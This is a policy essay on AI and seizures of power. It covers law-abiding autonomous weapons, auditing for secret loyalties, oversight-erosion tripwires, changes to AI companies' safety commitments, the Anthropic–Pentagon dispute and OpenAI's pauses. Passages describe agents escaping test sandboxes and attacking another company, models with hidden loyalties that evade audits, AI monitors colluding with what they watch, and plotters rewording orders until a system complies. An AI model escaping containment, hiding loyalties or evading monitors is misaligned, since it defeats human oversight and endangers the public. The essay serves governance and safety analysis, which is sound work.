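Armies have good reasons to automate. Robots can clear mines, carry supplies under fire and attack positions where soldiers would otherwise die. Automation may also spare civilians. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce accidental harm. Autonomous weapons can also keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to a pilot.

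Competition strengthens these arguments. American officials have said that they may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if rivals do. A democracy that keeps its army safe from coups can still lose a war, and the later Forethought article accepts that safeguards which slow adoption have a real downside. Competition is a better argument against some limits than others. Extra approvals could be dangerous in a fast battle abroad, but requiring legislative consent before armed robots operate in the country's own cities would rarely affect a war overseas.

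Automation might even make coups less likely. By Forethought's count, human armies carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so human soldiers are far from perfect safeguards. If fifty commanders each independently refuse an unlawful order 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one refuses is about 92 percent. An AI system that refused unlawful orders more often than that would be more likely to produce a refusal than the commanders. If the commanders shared a cover story, the system would need to refuse only about 46 percent of the time.

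Law-abiding military AI does not yet seem close. Forethought says that current military AI is designed only to follow instructions and leaves legal compliance to human operators. A law-abiding system would have to judge disputed orders, including some that look valid when given but that a court would later overturn. A system that refused too often could lose a battle. A plotter with capable AI advisers might also find a legal argument that the system accepts.

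### What inspectors would have to verify

A promise that robots will refuse illegal orders is worth little until outsiders can test it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system obeys fewer than one in a hundred unlawful orders, inspectors need about 300 varied tests without a failure. For one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. Those figures assume that the tests resemble the orders a plotter would give, but a plotter would search for a wording that the system would obey. If each new wording has a 1 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, a hundred tries give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The system should therefore report refused orders to someone outside the chain of command, so that nobody can keep trying in private.

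Ordinary tests could also miss a secret loyalty that responds only to a particular signal. Inspectors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. They would also have to confirm that the army is using the model they examined. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training and storing copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If the model were later changed, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies, but this check cannot reveal a loyalty that was there from the start.

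Command rights are easier to check than loyalty. During an exercise, inspectors could have one official try to activate a large group of robots without the required approvals, and see whether the software blocks the command. The tests should include emergency modes and maintenance accounts, which might bypass the normal rules. Similar drills could test the off-switch on robots chosen at random.

The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The office is also part of the department whose weapons it tests, so an independent check on a president would need testers who answer to Congress or the courts.

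The off-switch may be the hardest feature to guarantee, because a robot built to fight without radio contact may never receive the order to stop. One solution is for robots inside the country to shut down after a few hours unless they receive a new code from an independent body, while robots abroad could operate for weeks without one. Jamming would then disable the domestic robots instead of leaving them running with no way to stop them. But an enemy could exploit this during an invasion, so the army would still need some human soldiers or remotely piloted weapons at home.

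## How can the weakening of oversight be recognised in time?

Inspectors can test a robot's command software only while they are allowed to enter the building, see the records and publish what they find. A leader planning an executive coup has good reason to take that access away early, so its loss is itself a warning sign. Political scientists have long studied how elected leaders weaken courts, legislatures and watchdogs, and much of their work applies to the oversight of AI.

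### What research on democratic erosion offers

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo observed that open coups and election-day fraud had become less common, while "executive aggrandizement", in which leaders gradually expand their own power, had become more common. Leaders usually do this by legal means, such as a vote in parliament. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt listed four warning signs that a politician is dangerous: rejecting democratic rules, denying that opponents are legitimate, tolerating violence, or being willing to restrict opponents' civil liberties. Voters can look for these signs before an election. But the signs depend heavily on what someone says in public, so they are less useful for judging company executives and generals, who don't have to campaign.

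Other researchers rate what governments do. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks country experts narrow questions, such as whether the legislature investigates unlawful acts by the executive in practice. Typically five or more experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy index between 2024 and 2025, and some of the largest drops were in oversight of the executive. According to Pew Research Center (2026), V-Dem's measures of how far the legislature and the courts constrain the president fell to their lowest levels in over 100 years.

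V-Dem's scores describe a country on 31 December, and the report on 2025 came out on 17 March 2026, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) noted. An abuse in January 2025 therefore took 14 months to show up in the scores. Expert surveys can be faster. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports on a panel of several hundred political scientists who rate American democracy from 0 to 100 a few times a year. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, more than a year before V-Dem's report, and had recovered to 60 by July 2026. But a single overall score may reflect the experts' mood, and Bright Line Watch says their past forecasts of harmful events were too pessimistic.

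A rating also makes a poor trigger because it is imprecise. V-Dem's low and high estimates for the United States in 2025 were 0.51 and 0.62, a range that should contain the true value about 68 percent of the time. If a law had set a threshold at 0.60, the chance that the true score was still above it would have been more than one in four.

Some scholars doubt that the expert ratings measure real change. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng used indicators that need little judgment and found that governing parties around the world were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and that leaders were not evading term limits more often. Either experts had become gloomier, perhaps because of news coverage, or leaders had switched to subtler methods that these indicators miss. Little and Meng thought gloom explained at least part of the gap between the ratings and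 the indicators.

Knutsen, Marquardt and other members of the V-Dem team replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that narrow questions leave less room for general pessimism, and that their model gives less weight to an expert who diverges from the others. They concede that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once, but they found little evidence that this had happened. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* takes a middle position, estimating that the average level of democracy has stayed the same or declined modestly.

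The dispute is about global averages, and Little and Meng stressed in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they were not challenging the scores of particular countries. Drafters of a national tripwire still have to choose between the same kinds of evidence. A rule based on expert ratings could be triggered because experts' standards had changed. One based on election results would miss a president who stopped legislators from finding out how the army used AI. A rule based on specific events, such as the dismissal of an inspector, avoids much of both problems because the events have dates, outsiders can often check them, and they may happen years before an election is affected.

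### Eight events to watch for

The list below applies this approach to AI in government. It is only an illustration.

| Event | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors lose access to a government AI system | The auditors | A security breach forced a lockdown |
| A legislative committee stops receiving records it is entitled to | Committee members and staff | The records would expose intelligence sources |
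| An agency uses AI without keeping logs | Technical staff, archivists | A fault, or a privacy rule |
| The leader dismisses an inspector early | Anyone, if the post is public | Misconduct or poor work |
| An agency buys AI under emergency rules, without review | Budget officials, rival suppliers | A real war or disaster |
| An agency or AI company bars staff from reporting concerns | The staff and their lawyers | Protection of trade or military secrets |
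| Officials ignore a court order about AI | The judge and the parties | The order is unclear |
| Someone secretly changes the instructions a government AI system follows | The developer's engineers, or auditors who compare versions | An urgent security fix |

Some of these events silence the people who would report them. Auditors who have lost access can say so, but staff under a gagging agreement may be unable to reveal that the agreement exists. Each event therefore needs a second observer with a different employer. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid AI suppliers to retain any data, so the supplier may be unable to fill this role.

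Judges know best whether officials obey court orders. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (May 2026) reported a survey in which federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors rated the rule of law in the United States at its lowest level in at least a decade. By August 2026, a federal court had also held part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling, one of the events that Bright Line Watch tracks.

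### Why lawful steps can add up

Most of the eight events can be legal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had stopped presidents from removing the leaders of independent agencies at will. Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts considered the ruling a threat to democracy. A tripwire triggered only by illegal dismissals would now miss many of the dismissals that matter.

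The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele coined "Frankenstate" for a government built from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy but are monstrous in combination. She used it to criticise checklists that assess each rule separately, as a list of eight events might.

Rules can interact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency's logs would expose an abuse 60 percent of the time, and its staff would independently report one 50 percent of the time. With both safeguards, the chance of discovery is 80 percent. If the agency stops keeping logs, the chance drops to 50 percent, and a minister can truthfully say that staff are still free to speak. If the agency then bars them from speaking, the chance drops to zero. The second step does more damage than the first, although it might have looked just as minor on its own.

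### Counting events

One way to allow for interactions is to respond when any three of the eight events happen within a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each event has a 10 percent chance of happening in a harmless year and a 50 percent chance in a year with a real attempt, that the events are independent, and that a real attempt occurs in 2 percent of years.

| Events required | Harmless years with an alarm | Real attempts caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
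|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 99.6% | 3% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 10% |
| 3 | 4% | 86% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 64% | 72% |

If e is 0.5 and L is 100, the simple rule for acting justifies responding to an alarm at three events with a measure that does up to about 16 units of harm. That allows an inquiry or a freeze on purchases, but not a measure nearly as harmful as removing a leader by mistake.

The rule can go off too early because harmless events often happen together, as they would in a war. If a war raised the chance of each event to 30 percent, the rule would produce a false alarm in 45 percent of harmless war years.

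The alarm can also go off too late, or never. A patient leader could cause two events, wait just over a year, cause two more, and repeat this until all eight safeguards were gone, in a little over three years and without an alarm. To prevent this, legislators could keep each event on the count until somebody restores the lost safeguard. This would cause more false alarms because old events would add to later ones, but a harmless government could always lower the count by letting the auditors back in. Some events, such as open defiance of a final court order on the command of armed robots, are so serious that a single one should trigger a response.

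The US Democracy Threat Index, which Bright Line Watch runs with the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists 37 possible events for 2025–2026, of which 11 had happened by August 2026. A tripwire requiring any three events would have gone off before the index launched in December 2025, since four had already happened. One requiring three eighths of the list, or 14 events, would still not have gone off by August. It is also unclear which threshold would have been right. In July, 55 percent of the experts surveyed said that the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41 percent said that it had unfair elections and weak checks.

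Even with carefully worded events, the organisers had trouble counting how many had happened. A former vice admiral filed to run for Congress in January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty. This met the criteria for one event, but months later human forecasters were still giving that event a 7 percent chance when AI forecasters pointed out that it had already happened. Metaculus wrongly recorded another event, the use of troops in three or more large cities, and then annulled it. It dropped a question about mergers partly because answering it required information that wasn't public. Under an any-three rule, one such error could decide whether a government faces a response.

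A list of warning events can also reflect the political bias of whoever writes it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* notes that some questions mention payments to a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of corruption so far associated with Republicans. The organisers may have had good reasons to include it, but nobody can prove that they searched as hard for Democratic forms. The same problem affects the base rates for 2021–2024, because people wrote the questions in 2025 and then applied them to earlier years. For a tripwire, legislators could require both the government and the opposition to approve each event before an election, while neither knows who will be in office afterwards.

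### Records, alerts and people who speak up

Someone has to notice the events that signal weakening oversight. Forethought proposes comprehensive logging of the US government's AI use, with the logs treated as federal records, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. It also suggests a public tracker of executive orders, agency memos, emergency declarations, purchases and decisions to classify documents. A tracker would catch an emergency purchase that an agency had to publish, but not an informal understanding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* warns that a president might not need to pressure an AI company, since the company may do what the president wants in the hope of faster approval for its models.

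Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, so Forethought proposes that AI systems flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI companies already use a similar arrangement internally to catch AI agents that misbehave during research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, reviewing 5,000 serious flags from a single incident would take almost two years, although a company could add reviewers in an emergency. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A committee that meets once a week would take far longer to respond.

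Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Inspectors could likewise plant fake unlawful orders in a government AI system's logs and see whether an alert reaches the committee. They should also use monitors from a different developer, because an AI monitor may share blind spots with the system it watches, or even collude with it.

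Outside auditors depend on the access that the organisations they audit give them. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. A law could treat such redactions or dropped checks as a loss of access unless a judge had approved the restriction.

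Employees may see a problem before any auditor does, but speaking up can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denied the accusation. Outsiders can't tell whether this was retaliation, so a single dismissal is weak evidence of weakened oversight.

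Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, so it does little for those who report worrying but lawful steps. California's 2025 AI law includes protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would let workers take warnings to Congress or the Justice Department. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). A tripwire law could protect anyone who reports a listed event, whether or not it is illegal.

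### How reliable are audits for secret loyalties?

An AI system with a secret loyalty could corrupt the logs and alerts themselves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, conclude that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to find a sophisticated loyalty. Examining a model's internals can often reveal hidden behaviour that those tests miss, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining it with audits of the training data. But they describe all these methods as significantly underdeveloped.

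*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already give AI models simple secret loyalties that behavioural audits miss. These demonstrations are still far from a secretly loyal AI that could plan a coup. No one knows how often an audit would detect a more capable secretly loyal AI, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists measuring how well existing defences work as research still to be done.

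Passing an audit is weak evidence that an AI system has no secret loyalty. Suppose 2 percent of systems had one and an audit would find 30 percent of those. A system that passed would still have about a 1.4 percent chance of being disloyal. If audits found 95 percent, the chance would be about 0.1 percent. Until auditors can show that they find a similar share of the loyalties researchers plant as tests, officials should not treat a pass as a reason to remove other safeguards. A refusal to allow an audit is a useful warning even while audits are weak.

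### Secret programmes

Evidence is scarcest in military and intelligence work, where a seizure of power might begin. Forethought notes that legislators often lack the access and technical capacity to check these programmes, and that outside groups may achieve least in classified work. If a plotter could hide 40 percent of the listed events, the any-three rule would catch only 45 percent of real attempts. An open and harmless government would trigger the rule just as often in a war year, so parliament couldn't tell the two apart by counting events.

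In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and Senate investigators later had to work from written cables and other documents. An agency that holds the only copy of its AI logs could destroy them too. Sending a court an encrypted copy of each entry as the system creates it would be safer, because even people not allowed to read the contents could immediately see a gap.

Every quarter, inspectors with security clearance could also publish facts that reveal nothing about operations, such as whether the logs were complete, whether anyone had refused them access and whether any AI system had refused an order as unlawful. Forethought also proposes letting whistleblowers in national security take their concerns to Congress. Cleared inspectors and committee members can still come to identify with the agencies they oversee, so it would help if the opposition chose some of them.

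### When monitoring becomes surveillance

A complete record of how officials use AI would also show which of them questioned an order, consulted a lawyer or drafted a complaint. A leader planning a purge could use it to choose targets. Longview Philanthropy therefore wants to limit the purposes such logs can be used for and have judges control access to them. It also warns that a government could use tools for detecting secret loyalties to control how companies train their models.

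The danger is smaller if monitoring focuses on how power is used rather than on individuals. Inspectors need to know who can command a system, who changed its instructions and what it did with weapons or police files. They rarely need to see a clerk's private questions to an AI assistant, and never citizens' conversations. The law could require a judge's permission to search the logs for a named person, and require every search to be recorded in a register open to the opposition. A search by the executive without that permission could be added to the list of warning events.

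## What happened when AI companies' own advance commitments were tested?

Since 2023, several AI companies have promised in writing to add precautions, and if necessary to stop, once their systems reach stated levels of danger. By 2026 their systems had reached some of those levels, so we can check what the companies did.

### A capability, a test and a precaution

These promises are if-then commitments, which Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to delay release or stop further development if a model shows the stated capability before the precautions are ready.

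His main example is a model that could give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

It is difficult to test whether a model can help a novice build the weapon. The ideal experiment would compare novices trying to build it with the model's help to novices trying without it. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers might use a harmless pathogen that poses similar problems, or have a human expert play the AI in a chat to learn where novices get stuck. Most researchers just quiz the model. A model that fails an easy quiz is probably safe, but passing doesn't establish whether it is dangerous.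 Karnofsky warned in his later paper on tripwire capabilities that easy tests would stop being informative as models improved.

If-then commitments appealed both to people who expected a given capability soon, because they would get real precautions, and to people who never expected it, because they would lose only what was spent on testing. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would publish them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he was not a neutral judge, though he did call his thresholds a sketch.

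### What changed as the thresholds came closer

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company has revised the policy eight times since. Some revisions added checks, such as letting a trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews. The table lists changes that made the commitments looser or less specific, along with the reasons given in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

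| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general case that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests chosen in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months, not every three | Frequent testing left no time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
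| May 2025 | The security standard for the next level excludes sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | If one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
| July 2026 | Faster AI research doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress stays steady | The trend may continue without speeding up |

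Each reason is plausible, and a company that never revised a 2023 document would be following bad rules. But the timing is uncomfortable, because Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard eight days before first applying it to a model. By 2026 it also said it couldn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It has replaced its promised list of controls with a promise to argue that its systems are safe.

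The February 2026 rewrite caused the most anger. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the change, wrote that Anthropic could have said so in the policy if the promise had always depended on other companies. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

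Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. A four-month lead would therefore lead to a delay of at most about four months. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. This second promise lapses if even one competitor falls short, so with four competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the condition, it would apply only 41 percent of the time. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

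OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* changed in a similar direction. The original rule barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" after precautions. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, as judged by OpenAI's leaders. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework let the company choose precautions case by case. The third version, from September 2025, describes its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, which work only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

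All three companies thus make at least some of their restraint depend on what their rivals do. This is sensible if pausing alone would give the lead to someone worse, but it also lets each company cite the others as its reason for going ahead.

The July change to Anthropic's policy concerns the threshold most relevant to seizures of power, the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive price, or if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause. METR's rough estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed would put the company close to meeting the second condition, though METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on the risk assessment. The board and the trust must also approve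 it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its rivals are just as dangerous.

### Do the rules cover people who seize power?

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is defined by a person's attempt to seize power. The threshold for automated research comes closest, because Anthropic justifies it partly by the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from causing a catastrophe. These controls directly address the scenario in which a chief executive builds a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

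On its own, Anthropic does plan to keep logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and look for training data that conflicts with its published rules for its Claude models. That would give a tripwire an indicator and an observer. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the suspicious insider is the chief executive, who shares the final decision on whether development continues. It requires complaints about the safety officer to go to a board member but has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

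OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover only one method of gaining power, manipulation, so their frameworks would not cover a president who took power with loyal robots and never tried to persuade anyone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, counts election interference and the undermining of democratic processes as harmful manipulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework added a threshold for models that could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

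The companies' published rules for how their models should behave are more direct. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether that power remains subject to courts, elections or a free press. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

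A model that followed these rules would restore some of the refusals that are lost when automation replaces people. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and a military might want a specialised one. Whoever controls training can also train a model to follow different rules, so the published text protects the public only if outsiders can check which rules the company trained the model to follow.

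### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's hardest test came from the US Defense Department, a customer with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Both uses bear on seizures of power, since surveillance helps a ruler find opponents and autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

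The Defence Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its policy without the unconditional pause, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers an enemy might use for sabotage, or force it to cooperate under a law written for wartime production.

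Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons with no human involved. He also said AI could assemble scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the government may legally buy much of that data. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

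Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use. They objected to a private company dictating how the armed forces operate. In their view, existing law already set the limits, and commanders couldn't rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation after the deadline passed. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract allowed all lawful uses, although OpenAI said the contract also relied on existing law and policy to rule out mass domestic surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Restrictions that refer to current law or policy may weaken if the government changes it, and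 Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, is easy to rewrite.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had issued its designations under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

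The government has a good argument about legitimacy. Voters can remove a president but never elected Amodei, and a company that can veto military operations has a kind of power that tripwires are supposed to limit. Anthropic answers that any supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous, especially where the law hasn't caught up with the technology. That argument supports a restriction written into a contract beforehand better than it supports a switch the company could use at will. The government's argument is weakest in an executive coup, when the elected leader is the danger and may also control what counts as lawful. If Congress enacted the two restrictions, they would have democratic authority and would bind every supplier.

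Anthropic kept a promise here despite the harm to itself, in the same week that it dropped another. One possible reason is that everyone could tell whether the company had given up the restrictions, whereas a promise to pause depended on how it interpreted its own tests. But the refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, because OpenAI was ready to take over. General Xu's superiors also got around a refusal in 1989, by replacing him. Suppliers can maintain restrictions like these only if enough of them refuse together, and the designation showed the others what could happen to them if they did.

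### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, after AI agents escaped from the closed environments where it trained and tested them. The dates below come from OpenAI's publications and Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents are attacking the AI company Hugging Face. It soon halts research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. |
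| Late July | A two-week pause begins in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good results, for the newest models intended for release. |
| 7 August | OpenAI determines that its coming model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause. Its largest planned training run is still on hold. |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra meets the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. |
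| 20 September | An agent with no permitted internet access sends questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. A second pause begins. |
| 1 October | The second pause ends. |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the company's two reasons for slowing down. It doesn't name who made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

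OpenAI mostly improvised the pauses. The framework required safeguards during the development of a critical model, so the company had agreed on part of the response beforehand. But the first pause began before OpenAI had determined that Astra might be critical, and the published threshold concerned what a model could do, not whether agents had escaped. OpenAI also had not set a length for a pause or a test for ending one.

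OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming as it went. During the first pause, it strengthened its test environments, had people attack them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. The largest run had to wait until smaller ones gave more evidence that the model behaved as intended. For the second pause, OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the fix and done more attack testing. On 28 September, three days before that pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework for these documents.

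OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was over, and the second escape came a month after it announced its improvements. An outside inspector might have missed the same gap, but would have had no commercial reason to finish early.

The first pause led to a rule that is closer to a real tripwire. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule has an indicator, a threshold, an observer, a response and a deadline, and the default is to stop when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. By November a central system could also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier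 AI risk*. But everyone who can give that order works for OpenAI, so the rule would do little to restrain the company's leaders.

Anthropic did not join the August pause. It said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right, since its own agents had not attacked Hugging Face, but it assessed the need for a pause itself and would have lost from pausing.

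OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop when its rivals don't, but they were short. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival that kept working would increase the length of the tasks its systems could handle by about 9 percent during a two-week pause, and would more than triple it during a six-month pause. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would accept falling that far behind, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it dropped its promise.

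### A limit the companies would share

OpenAI next proposed that companies hold back together. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed changing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay with the same title, considered this a fancy way of setting no limits at all. That criticism is fair if each limit can be passed once a company declares its safeguards sufficient.

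The proposed measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published the company's own record.

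The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on private code kept out of training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Under a plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, no company would cross a first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

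Perplexity has advantages as an indicator. It is a single number that developers can measure before later training makes a model more capable, and it is less open to argument than whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining why he thought the measure inadequate. Each company tests on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. The same model would get a lower loss on tidy, repetitive code than on messy code, and a company near the limit could choose test code that kept it within the limit. An outside body could fix this by keeping one secret test for all companies.

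Kaplan's other objection would apply even with a common test. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from later training, mostly reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would treat the two models as equal, and Kaplan argued that companies would respond by scaling up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This would be a form of salami tactics that needs no secrecy, because companies would gain the capability the limit was meant to restrain while still obeying it.

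Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check compliance. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI had already started something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces assessments by METR and three other organisations, with procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. Having such evaluators measure every company against the same limit would be a modest step. No company has offered them the power to stop a training run, which would be a much larger step.

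A shared limit on capability would not restrict who controls it, but it could still make a seizure of power harder. If the leaders stopped at the limit, their rivals would catch up, and nobody would have exclusive access to the most capable systems for long. But if one company secretly continued for six months while the others kept to the limit, the limit would make a seizure easier, because that company's systems could then be far ahead of anyone else's.

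## Which responses could be agreed in advance, and who would carry them out?

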